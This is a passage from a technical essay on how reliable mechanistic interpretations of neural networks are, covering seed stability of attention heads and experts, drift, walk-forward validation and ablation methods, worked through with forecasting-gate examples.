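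### Attention heads and experts in retrained language models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most configurations and five for those the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another, comparing heads by the cosine similarity of their attention weights on 100 prompts. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches.

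In a model with eight layers, the average stability of the heads was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered it. Training with a different form of weight decay, which discourages large parameters, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable but hardly changed how well those models predicted. Two developers could therefore train models that predict about equally well and find that the heads are reproducible to different degrees.

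The scores probably overstate how much the heads have in common. Several heads in one model can match the same head in another. The first token in these models can attend only to itself, so that part of the attention pattern is identical in every head. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours more than those in the middle did, and a head that resembles many others is easy to match. Two attention-sink heads would match very well even if both were nearly inactive.

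In later layers, removing an unstable head tended to hurt predictions more than removing a stable one, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Attention heads with the same role can also appear in different positions across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed heads that attend to the previous token in several seeds of the Pythia language models. These heads emerged at similar times in training but in varying positions, usually in layer 3 or layer 4 of the smallest model. A claim about a particular numbered head would therefore not hold after retraining, unlike the claim that such models develop a previous-token head.

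For routers, Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the experts in models trained from two seeds. They listed the 20 words that each expert promoted most, then matched each list to the most similar one among the 1,024 experts in the same layer of the other model. The average Jaccard similarity between matched lists was 0.15 in one design and 0.13 in another, or about five shared words out of 20.

They describe this as about 500 times the chance level of 0.0003. But 0.0003 is the expected similarity of two randomly chosen lists, and they had picked the best match of 1,024. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, two random lists of 20 share a word about once in 80 comparisons. The best of 1,024 random lists will almost always share at least one, for a similarity of about 0.03. The experts' overlap is therefore closer to five times the chance level. This overlap is still good evidence that some roles recur,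 but most of the words on even the best-matched lists were different.

The experts' parameters were no more similar than random vectors. This isn't evidence that the experts do different things, because the entries of a model's internal vectors have no fixed order. Two models could perform the same computation with those entries arranged differently, and their parameters would look unrelated in a direct comparison.

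### The same training task, different rules

Differences between seeds can stay hidden until a model is given a new kind of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The models had one to three layers and varied in their number of heads and weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations was trained 15 times, using five sets of initial parameters and three orderings of the data.

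Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Every training string satisfied either both rules, as (()) does, or neither, as (() does. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two kinds.

Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as )(, which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Of the 270 models, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly on these strings, and about 10% followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer and no weight decay, used only the first bracket. Depth and weight decay explained much of the variation, but the seed also had an effect. Changing only the initial parameters or only the order of the data often made a difference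 of at least 10 percentage points in the share of strings that a model rejected, and in extreme cases more than 90.

Attention on the familiar strings helped predict which rule a model would follow. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which the nesting rule forbids. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

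The heads did not necessarily carry out the rule. When Li and colleagues made all attention weights equal, models whose heads consistently attended to the forbidden positions followed the nesting rule less. But models with a second type of head, which attended to those positions only if the string also ended in one, followed it more. The second type was a sign that a model had learned the nesting rule, even though the head's attention worked against the rule on the new strings.

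The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. An analyst who tested the heads only on data like the training set would have concluded that their attention patterns hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the result in 79 language models that differed essentially only in their seed. The models turned statements into questions, and their training sentences were consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Some models had an early head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and about 76% of these moved the main auxiliary in new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the models without such a head also did. Removing the heads' attention patterns changed the results by less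 than one percentage point.

Weights can therefore help predict a model's behaviour even when the effect claim about them is false, but this requires many trained models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known. The weights also have to predict better than simpler information, such as the training settings. When Li and colleagues predicted the rules of held-out bracket models, predictions from the training settings alone had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for predictions from the heads. For combinations of depth and weight decay missing from the comparison data, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads.

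### What disagreement and agreement prove

Madhyastha and Jain argue that if a model performs a task well, the factors behind its decision on a given text should be roughly the same whatever the seed. This consistency is reasonable to hope for in a design, but it cannot test whether an explanation is true of a particular model. Caraker and colleagues prove this for rankings of inputs. If one model relies more on a tumour's perimeter and another relies more on its area, any ranking that places one input above the other is false of one of the models. A single ranking can be true of both only if it leaves the two inputs unranked.

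Disagreement between seeds undermines the design claim first. If the gate in the bottled-water model rises with volatility in six runs and falls in four, even after matching, then networks of this design do not reliably learn to rely more on recent sales when volatility is high. The gates also no longer support the world claim, because models with the opposite rule forecast equally well, though the claim might still be true. The disagreement is not evidence against the effect claim about any one of the ten models. Likewise, the run-to-run variation in the Temporal Fusion Transformer's importances does not show that they were wrong about any particular run.

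Models that learn different weights may still work the same way. If the experts' outputs have no fixed scale, one run can have a small gate and a large expert output where another has the reverse. Holding the gate at its average in every run would help settle this. If the forecasts change by similar amounts on the same days, the models may depend on volatility in the same way.

Agreement between runs supports the design claim, but a few runs are not strong evidence. If all five independent runs show a pattern, up to 45% of future runs could still lack it, at the 95% confidence level. With ten runs the limit is 26%, and with 50 it is about 6%.

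Agreement is much weaker evidence for the effect claim. The runs share their data, architecture and training penalties, so they can also share a misleading pattern. For example, language models repeatedly form attention sinks, whose value vectors often contribute little. The bottled-water gate could likewise rise with volatility in all 50 runs but hardly affect the forecasts in any of them.

### Averaging over seeds

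Developers often average the predictions of several runs, which makes the result less dependent on any one seed. The average of the runs' gates does not describe this combined model, even when the experts match. Suppose two runs make these forecasts on the same volatile day:

| | Gate on recent forecast | Recent forecast | Seasonal forecast | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.8 | 150 | 100 | 140 |
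| Run B | 0.2 | 110 | 140 | 134 |
| Average | 0.5 | 130 | 120 | 137 |

The combined forecast is 137 cases, but a gate of 0.5 applied to the average recent and seasonal forecasts would give 125. Averaging the contributions gives the correct total. The recent forecasts contribute 120 and 22 cases, for an average of 71, and the seasonal ones contribute 20 and 112, for an average of 66, which add up to 137. An analyst can average the effects of an intervention in the same way if they make the same change in every run.

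Averaging explanations across models is riskier when only one of the models is in use. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over 25 or more models, without changing the deployed model. In their simulation of a lender with 25 equally valid models, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason. But the average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, so it can be wrong about the deployed model. If that model rejected someone mainly because of a small bonus, but salary ranks first in the average, the applicant receives a stable reason that is false for their decision.

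Averaging can also combine models that follow different rules. If half the bracket models count brackets and half check nesting, they all agree on strings like the ones in training. But the counting models accept ")(" and the nesting models reject it, so the average prediction is near 0.5 and follows neither rule. The individual predictions are more informative because they show on which strings the models disagree, and so where the choice of rule matters.

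## Does a rule read from the weights hold in later periods?

An interpretation that passes every test on three years of data can still be wrong in the fourth year. Suppose the bottled-water gate rises with volatility, the rise changes the forecasts, and both results appear in every training run. When the supermarket chain then uses the model on new data, the interpretation that the model relies on recent data in volatile periods can fail in three ways.

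### The pattern, its effect and the relation behind it

The pattern in the weights can disappear, even if the model's parameters never change. Suppose the gate actually responds to temperature, and sales in the first three years were volatile mainly during heatwaves. If promotions in cool weeks cause most of the volatility in year four, the gate will no longer rise when sales are volatile.

The pattern can also persist while its effect on the forecasts shrinks. When the recent and seasonal forecasts are 40 cases apart, the rise in g from 0.27 to 0.82 moves the forecast by 22 cases. If the gap narrows to 4 cases in year four, the same rise moves it by only about 2.

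Finally, the relation in the data that made the rule useful can break down. The gate still rises in volatile weeks and changes the forecasts, but recent sales are no longer the better predictor in those weeks, so the rule makes the forecasts worse. A company that tracks only accuracy might notice this failure, but it could easily miss the other two.

Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs, and concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, looked for the effect of covariate shift alone, using card transactions and an isolation forest that detects fraud. An isolation forest has no attention or gates, but the same experiment would work on a model that has them. Ozechi trained one detector on the earliest 60% of the transactions and ran it unchanged on four later windows. Between 54% and 70% of the input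 features had shifted in each window, while tests found no change in how the features related to fraud.

To test the explanations, Ozechi replaced the five features ranked most important for each transaction with typical values. This changed the detector's score by 3.49% in the first window and 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9.1%. The rankings stayed similar across windows, so checking their stability would not have revealed the decline. Ozechi attributes the decline to drift. However, a detector trained on the last window also had a smaller score change there than on the first window, so some of the decline probably comes from the later transactions rather than the model's age.

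### Frozen models and yearly refits

If a model is frozen, any change in its gates must come from its inputs. Many forecasters refit their model every year, which gives it new parameters. A change in the gates can then come from the new inputs, a new relation the model has learned, or randomness in training.

Suppose the correlation between the bottled-water gate and volatility is 0.6 in one year's model and 0.3 in the next. If five seeds trained on the first year's data give correlations from 0.2 to 0.7, chance alone could explain the drop. If they all fall between 0.55 and 0.65, the new data probably caused it. An analyst therefore needs several seeds for each refit. Running the old and new models on the same days also helps, because any difference between their gates must then come from the refit.

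*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) takes a less demanding precaution by starting the original and retrained models from the same initial parameters. This removes one source of chance, but training on different data can still produce a quite different solution. Chance can be the larger factor. In Caraker and colleagues' tumour rankings, it accounted for about 63% of the instability they saw when the data also varied.

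Refits also make it hard to match state labels over time. A model might sort the market into states, with the most volatile one labeled "crisis" at every refit. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) orders its states by volatility and warns that the state at a given rank may not be the same economic state across refits.

An interpretation of an older model may still be partly true of its retrained successor. Ozechi took the features that explained the frozen detector's decisions and replaced them in the inputs of detectors retrained on newer data. This changed the scores 72 to 77% as much as replacing the features from the new detectors' own explanations, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing random features. The old explanations were therefore a useful rough guide to the new detectors, though less accurate than fresh ones, and the gap did not grow over the four windows.

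### Walk-forward evaluation, purging and sealed holdouts

Walk-forward evaluation imitates how a forecaster would have used a model at the time. The analyst trains the model on past data, tests it on the next period, then moves forward and repeats. In *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, for example, Ye and Borde (2026) developed each model on two years of US stock data and tested it on the following quarter. The first test quarter began in April 2018, and the thirtieth ended in October 2025.

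The training window can expand to include all past data or roll forward at a fixed length. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) uses rolling windows because they keep the amount of training data constant. With an expanding window, a gate might look clearer in later years only because the model had more training data.

Testing in time order limits how much of the data can be used for tests. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proved that if every model trains only on data from before its test period, the smallest training share and the share of the data used for testing cannot add up to more than 1. If the first model needs 60% of the data, at most 40% is left for tests. Shuffling the days avoids this limit but can make a model appear to have skill it lacks, because it puts training days right beside test days, where they share the most information. On pure noise,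 Li found a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes when the five test sets consisted of shuffled days, and 0.004 when each was a continuous block.

Even in time order, the training data can overlap the test period if the target covers several days. Suppose the chain forecasts total sales over the next five days, and the first test forecast is made at the close of day 101. A training example from day 98 has a target that runs to day 103, which nobody could have known on day 101. Purging removes such examples, which here are those from days 97 to 100. For a target h days ahead, it removes the last h − 1 training rows. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a forecasting application and warns that the software does not remove these rows automatically. Some analysts also leave a further gap, called an embargo. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* uses a 20-day embargo because some of its inputs summarise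 the previous 20 days and would otherwise overlap too.

None of this stops an analyst from running the whole evaluation fifty times and keeping the best design. A sealed holdout prevents this by reserving a final period that nobody examines until the analyst has pre-registered (written down) which models and hypotheses to test on it. The analyst then tests on that period only once.

However, testing on a later period can expose only problems that differ between periods. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) learned this from their own work, as they report in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. Mamba is a network that keeps a running summary of a sequence, and its gate controls how much each new day changes that summary. An earlier version of the paper reported that features inside a Mamba model of US stocks identified rising, falling and sideways markets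 perfectly (an F1 of 1.00), and it described one layer's gate as a crisis detector. The result held in a later period and in the crises of 2008 and 2020.

But Roy and colleagues had defined the three regimes using market variables that were also among the model's inputs, and had trained the model to name the regime as a side task. Both problems affected every period, so success in each one didn't show what the model had learned from stock returns. Without the side task and the three overlapping inputs, F1 fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple classifier using the raw inputs and 0.364 for the same analysis of an untrained Mamba. The average gate value now differed by only about 1% between rising and falling markets, and Roy and colleagues withdrew the claim about a crisis detector.

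### Measuring a shift in attention

Lim and colleagues proposed a way to find regime changes from the attention weights of a Temporal Fusion Transformer. They average the weights on each past position over all dates to get a typical pattern ᾱ, and then measure how far the pattern α on a given date is from it:

distance = √(1 − Σⱼ √(ᾱⱼαⱼ))

The distance is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if their weight falls on entirely different positions. If the model forecasts several days ahead, Lim and colleagues average the distance over those days. They treat values above 0.3 as a sign of a significant regime.

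Suppose a sales model attends to the past four days:

| | Four days ago | Three days ago | Two days ago | Yesterday | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pattern | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Calm day | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Volatile day | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

For the volatile day, the square roots are 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.45, which add up to 0.80. The square root of 0.20 is 0.45, which is above the threshold.

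Whether this shift matters to the forecast can depend on the past sales. Suppose the model forecasts by averaging past sales with these weights. If sales over the four days were 120, 124, 118 and 122 cases, the typical pattern gives 121 cases and the volatile day's pattern gives 122. If sales were 60, 100, 140 and 180, the two patterns give 120 and 162. The distance between the patterns is 0.45 for both sets of sales because it depends only on the weights.

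Lim and colleagues applied the measure to the volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The distance peaked in volatile periods such as the 2008 financial crisis. When volatility was low, the model spread its attention evenly over past days, and when volatility was high, it concentrated on sharp changes in trend. But they calculated this on the training period, 2001 to 2015, so it is not evidence that the pattern holds later. The typical pattern also includes dates after 2008, so this calculation could not have been used to spot the crisis as it happened. Their retraining test with a fixed attention matrix removed all variation in attention, so it does not show how much these particular shifts mattered. A more direct test would impose the typical pattern on the dates above the threshold and measure how much the forecasts change.

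A gate's weights can shift with market conditions even when the inputs measuring those conditions add almost nothing to accuracy. In Ye and Borde's stock model, the gate combines four experts, each of which corrects a basic forecast of a stock's volatility. The gate's inputs include two measures of current volatility, one for the market and one for the stock, and across 30 seeds the expert weights were clearly correlated with both. Yet when Ye and Borde trained the model without these two inputs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual volatility fell only from 0.5469 to 0.5466. Responding to volatility may still be useful, since the gate also receives the stock's own past volatility and could have used that instead.

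### A gate that the design had weakened

Sarkar (2026), in *Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?*, followed one regime gate from its equations to a sealed holdout. The Adaptive Financial Transformer (AFT) forecasts stock returns from a window of past days. It sorts its inputs into 11 groups, and a sub-network that summarises the state of the market gives each group g a softmax weight w_g. A second set of softmax weights, π_g, is learned but stays the same for every input. The model also calculates how similar each pair of days is within each group, as a number M_g between −1 and 1. It then adds this bias to the attention score for the pair:

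B = s × Σ π_g w_g M_g

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1.

The trouble comes from multiplying two sets of weights that each sum to 1. With G groups, every π_g starts at 1/G, so the total weight on the similarities is

Σ π_g w_g = (1/G) × Σ w_g = 1/G

This is true whatever the gate does. If the gate puts all its weight on one group, that group gets 1/11 and the others get nothing. With s at 0.62, the bias can't be larger than 0.62/11, or about 0.057. With the gate's weights alone, the limit would be 0.62.

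The same factor weakens the training signal. A slight change in w_g changes B by s × π_g × M_g times as much, and this factor is again at most 0.057. The gate therefore starts with little influence and receives only a weak training signal to increase it. Many networks can make up for a small gate by enlarging the signal it multiplies, but here neither M_g nor s can exceed 1. The two sets of weights could in principle overcome this by concentrating on the same group. If both put 0.9 on it, their product would be 0.81.

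When Sarkar trained the AFT on Apple's share price from five seeds, the gate weights were nearly equal. The smallest averaged 0.078 and the largest 0.105, compared with 0.091 for equal weights. The gate's entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal, was 0.9982 of its maximum. The standard deviation of the bias was 0.020 times that of the ordinary attention scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, a bias of 0.020 multiplies a day's attention weight by only about 1.02 before the softmax rescales the weights. A plot of the gates with a stretched enough axis might still show them moving with the market.

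Sarkar also tested a repaired version, AFT-R, which divides each product π_g w_g by the sum of all the products so they add up to 1 again. This raised the bias to 0.249 times the scale of the attention scores and made the gate less uniform, with an entropy of 0.9628 of the maximum. The forecasts did not improve. The table gives the average error in forecasting Apple's return over the next five days, on 409 test dates from May 2024 to December 2025.

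| Forecast | Mean absolute error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| AFT | 3.15 |
| AFT without either addition to the attention scores | 3.15 |
| AFT without the market summary and gate | 3.26 |
| AFT-R | 3.19 |
| Ordinary transformer | 3.41 |
| Average return in the training data | 3.08 |

One of the two additions in the second row is B, and the other depends on how far apart the days are. None of the three altered versions differed significantly from the AFT. The AFT had a lower error than the ordinary transformer. Because removing the additions made no significant difference, Sarkar attributes the lower error to details of how the attention layer was programmed.

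Forecast errors are weak evidence of whether a gate had any effect here, because none of the trained models beat the average past return. If a model has no skill, its gate could change the forecasts substantially without making them measurably better or worse. The small size of the bias is therefore stronger evidence that the original gate did nothing. AFT-R's bias was much larger, so its results show that the gate did not help, but not that it had no effect on individual forecasts.

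The first version of Sarkar's paper reported ablation results for these components. Sarkar later audited that version, could not find the numbers in the output of any experiment, and withdrew them.

### From development to the holdout

Sarkar then moved to a larger dataset of 500 companies in the S&P 500, refitting the models every year on an expanding window and purging overlapping targets. Sarkar based every design decision on the development years, 2016 to 2022. Sarkar sealed the 2023 to 2025 data, pre-registered the systems and hypotheses, and then ran the holdout evaluation once.

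The study uses two measures of success. The first is rank correlation, which compares a model's daily ranking of the stocks with the order of their actual returns over the following days. A perfect ranking would score 1 and guessing would score 0, and in this field even 0.03 is useful. The second is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. A strategy that earns 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has an annual ratio of 0.5. Sarkar's strategies buy the fifth of stocks with the best forecasts and sell the fifth with the worst.

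Regime gating was no more useful here than for Apple. For returns over 21 days, the AFT's average rank correlation in development was 0.033, compared with 0.032 for both AFT-R and an ordinary transformer. In the holdout, all three correlations were slightly negative, between −0.016 and −0.019.

Market conditions did seem to matter for a much simpler signal. Five-day reversal ranks stocks by how much they fell over the past five days, expecting them to recover. In the development period, its rank correlation with returns was significantly higher when markets were under stress, as measured by the VIX, market volatility and the spread of returns across stocks (p ≤ 0.031). This agreed with an established theory that investors earn more for buying what others are selling when buyers are scarce. The finding did not replicate in the holdout, where no measure of market conditions significantly predicted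 the success of reversal. The p-value for the VIX was 0.52, and the smallest for any measure was 0.067. A weaker relation may still exist, since the three-year holdout provides less evidence than the seven-year development period.

Sarkar had also built a trading gate, which is separate from the gate inside the AFT. It acts on a combination of five rankings: three from machine-learning models, one from five-day reversal and one from 21-day reversal. A regression predicts from market conditions whether the combined ranking will succeed, and the strategy trades only if the prediction is positive. These are the Sharpe ratios after trading costs of 0.05% per trade, for the versions that also limit unnecessary trading:

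| Forecast horizon | Period | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2018–2022 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 5 days | 2023–2025 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 21 days | 2018–2022 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 21 days | 2023–2025 | 0.08 | −0.33 |

The gate nearly doubled the five-day system's Sharpe ratio in the very period in which the relation between stress and reversal failed to appear.

### How a gate can pay when its explanation fails

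The explanation was about reversal, which supplies only two of the five rankings in the combination the gate controls. The gate may have avoided periods in which the other three did badly. The regression also learns from new results as they arrive, so by 2025 it need not have relied on the relation that Sarkar found in the data up to 2022. Similarly, an analyst might explain a bottled-water gate's success by heatwaves. If promotions later cause the volatile weeks, the gate may still improve the forecasts because recent sales reflect promotions too.

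The gated system's lead must come from higher returns before costs rather than lower trading costs, because doubling the cost per trade lowers the Sharpe ratio by about 0.3 with or without the gate.

Chance could account for all of it. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, gives an approximation in which the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. For three years that is 0.58, so neither 0.34 nor 0.62 is clearly different from zero. The comparison between them is somewhat more precise because the two systems hold the same stocks whenever the gate is open, which was on 65% of the dates when the strategy could trade. If returns vary equally on the other dates, the two systems' returns have a correlation of about √0.65, or 0.81, and the standard error of the difference is

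√(2 × (1 − 0.81) / 3) ≈ 0.36

The observed difference of 0.28 is less than one standard error. A difference of that size would become significant at the 5% level only after about 19 years of such results.

The 0.62 was also the highest of the 12 holdout Sharpe ratios that Sarkar lists for different systems. According to a formula in Pav's paper, the best of ten independent strategies with no skill would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.91 over three years. Sarkar's systems overlap heavily, so picking the best inflates the Sharpe ratio less here, but it still inflates it. The gate also hurt the five-day system in development and the 21-day system in the holdout. Its effect changed sign between periods at both horizons, so it is hard to say that the gate kept helping.

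Three years of data provide even less evidence for judging a rule about regimes, because neighbouring days usually belong to the same spell of one regime. In Roy and colleagues' classification of the US market, a spell lasted 47 trading days on average, so three years would contain about 16 spells, divided among three kinds of market. On new data, the evidence for the Residual Switching Network's gate came from a single spike in volatility.

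Results from a longer period can also mislead. Sarkar made the 21-day system the main hypothesis because it had done better over the seven years of development, but its rank correlation in the holdout was 0.0003. The five-day system, a secondary choice, reached 0.0172 (one-sided p = 0.038) and was positive in each of the three years. Sarkar says that a single holdout cannot show whether this difference was luck. Because the results for those three years are now known, a new sealed test of the five-day system and its gate would need data from 2026 onwards or from another market.

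## How can an interpretation be tested before it is relied on?

Suppose the bottled-water analyst wants to tell the chain's planners that the model relies on recent data in turbulent periods. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so an interpretation that fails an early check needs no further testing.

### Write the rule down as numbers

"Turbulent" and "trusts" are vague enough to fit many plots. Before opening any test data, the analyst should therefore set a cut-off for volatile days, for example a volatility above 0.2, and write down predictions such as these:

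- The rank correlation between g and volatility will be at least 0.5.
- Holding g at its mean will raise the forecast error by at least 1%.

The second prediction also specifies in advance which effects are too small to matter. If a prediction fails, the analyst can revise the rule but then needs new data to test it.

Li and Sreedhar (2026) did this in *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of grammatical rules that small language models learn and then lose during training. They registered each of their 42 predictions before reading the data it concerned. Twenty-two came true, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored, either because the measurement failed a check on its own validity or because an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities. An analyst of gates could similarly count a result neither for nor against an interpretation if changing the gate produces absurd forecasts, such as negative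 sales.

### Does the gate vary, and by more than coincidence?

A rule about when a gate rises has no practical importance if the gate hardly varies. To check this, the analyst should convert the gate's standard deviation into forecast units. If the recent and seasonal forecasts are 40 cases apart, a standard deviation of 0.01 in the gate g moves the forecast by only 0.4 cases, and the gate needs no further interpretation.

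Averaging can also hide variation. If one unit's gate goes from 0.2 to 0.8 while another's goes from 0.8 to 0.2, their average stays at 0.5. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, tested whether the forget gate of a recurrent network, which sets how much old memory each unit keeps, shows how much a new observation typically changes the next forecast. The gate did not track this quantity when read directly, but a linear formula fitted to the full set of gate values did. Fitting the formula required examples with known answers. The formula shows that the gates encode this information, but not what the network does with it.

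If the gate does vary, the next step is to check whether the pattern would appear without the rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with random parameters. A second null keeps the trained gate and shuffles the regime labels. Shuffling single days makes this test too easy to pass, because gates and volatility both change slowly, and two slow series often line up by chance. It is better to slide the whole series of labels by a random number of days, moving the end to the beginning, so that the labels keep their long spells. If 6 of 99 such shifts give a correlation at least as high as the real one, p is (6 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.07.

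If the pattern is no stronger than in the untrained networks, the architecture or its inputs may produce it without any learning. If the gate matches the true labels no better than the shifted ones, it may be following something else that also changes slowly, such as the season.

### Three ways to change the gate

Changing g to g′ changes the forecast by

(g′ − g) × (recent forecast − seasonal forecast)

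The analyst can choose g′ in three ways, each of which answers a different question. These error figures are invented:

| Gate used in the test year | Mean error, cases |
|---|---|
| The model's own gate | 10.0 |
| Fixed at its mean, 0.45 | 10.6 |
| The model's own values, shuffled across dates | 11.1 |
| The stated rule: 0.82 on volatile days, 0.27 on others | 10.1 |

Fixing the gate at its mean tests whether its variation affects the forecasts. On the volatile day from the earlier calculation, the forecast would fall from 133 cases to 118. The mean should come from the days being tested, since a mean from the training years could also change the gate's average level. If the forecasts hardly change, the effect claim fails for this model.

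Shuffling keeps all the gate's values but assigns them to the wrong dates. It tends to do more damage than fixing the gate at a constant, for reasons unrelated to the rule. If the gap between the two forecasts is unrelated to the gate, the mean squared change in the forecasts is proportional to the variance of g under fixing and twice as large under shuffling, because shuffling replaces one varying value with another. If shuffling hurts accuracy and fixing does not, the gate's timing is no better than a constant, and the misplaced variation causes the damage.

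Replacing the gate with the stated rule tests the rule itself. Here the rule recovers (10.6 − 10.1)/(10.6 − 10.0), or 83%, of the accuracy lost by fixing the gate. If it recovered almost none, the gate would matter for some reason other than the one the analyst gave. As with the programs that replaced attention heads, a good result is evidence for the rule only if fixing the gate lowers accuracy.

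### Compare with a simpler model

A gate may affect one model's forecasts without being needed for the task. To test whether it is needed, the analyst can train a simpler model that uses a constant blend, or one that calculates the blend from volatility with a two-parameter formula. If the simpler model forecasts equally well, the chain could use it instead, and the blending rule would be known because someone wrote it.

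*KALEIDO* (October 2026) blends several forecasts using weights that sum to 1. Replacing these with equal weights increased the error in 23 of 24 combinations of dataset and forecast length. On electricity data, the error rose by 71 to 97% because poor forecasts then counted as much as good ones. The best single forecast, chosen with hindsight, had an error 4.2% higher on average than the blend.

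In *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), by contrast, freezing the gate or changing its form made little difference over three seeds. The forecaster also learns which series should share information. The learned pattern of connections, a random fixed pattern and one based on correlations each had the lowest error in two of six settings. There is little reason to think that forecasts in general depend on the learned connections, even if a plot of them looks sensible.

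The comparison with equal weights in *KALEIDO* shows that it matters which forecasts get more weight. Testing whether changes in the weights over time also matter would require holding each weight at its own average instead.

### Interventions that create unfamiliar inputs

Shuffling one quantity while leaving the others unchanged creates combinations that never occurred in training. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

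Hooker and Mentch used simulated data with ten features and known coefficients to measure how shuffling a feature's values distorts estimates of its importance. Two features had a correlation of 0.9 and the same coefficient as three independent ones, so all five should have tied. Linear models ranked them correctly, but random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. Shuffling had made these flexible models extrapolate to regions with no training data, and their odd predictions there inflated the pair's importance scores. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing a feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature only among cases with similar values of the other features.

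The problem also arises inside a network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly any change to one component gives the rest of the model a combination of signals it has never received. For a gate deep in a network, an analyst could reduce this problem by swapping values only between days in the same month with similar temperatures. The problem is less serious for the bottled-water gate, because it acts at the last step and any value from 0 to 1 gives a forecast between the two being blended.

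Zero is usually a poor replacement value. Setting the gate to zero makes the bottled-water model purely seasonal, a drastic change that barely tests a rule for when g rises. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as arbitrary for the model, so it repeats its main experiments with average values. An average suits a claim about when a gate changes, because it removes the information that varies across inputs and keeps what is constant (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024).

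### Components that compensate

Removing one component can also change what the others contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer sometimes had a larger effect than before, which partly compensated for the removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to calculate this compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other components have made up 0.3. The 0.2 correctly measures how much the output depends on the head through all routes, but it understates what the head directly contributes.

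Such components may not be reacting to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers reduced the true–false signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of other units at each dose:

contribution = own part + γλ

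Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 52 had a clearly negative γ, so they were already counteracting the main neurons in the normal model, and removing the signal stopped this. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

On this account, removing a component completely gives only one point on a line, and zero, average and borrowed values land at different points that the researcher has not chosen. An analyst can use graded changes to a gate instead:

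g′ = mean + λ(g − mean), with λ = 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0

The effect is more believable if the forecasts change steadily with λ than if they change only at the last step, because a sudden change could mean the model has entered an unfamiliar state.

If two gates carry the same information, fixing only one may have no effect, so the analyst should also fix both together. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with the inputs to forecasting models. Scores from removing one input at a time understated the importance of inputs that could substitute for each other.

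### Scores that reward keeping more words

Some tests of faithfulness treat importance scores as probabilities. Soft-NS, a measure for language models, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and blanks out the rest. If d is the resulting change in the model's prediction and d₀ is the change when every word is blank, then

Soft-NS = (d₀ − d)/d₀, or 0 if this is negative

A high value is supposed to mean that the words the explanation identifies are enough for the prediction. The companion metric, Soft-NC, uses the same probabilities to remove words and gives a higher score when the prediction changes more.

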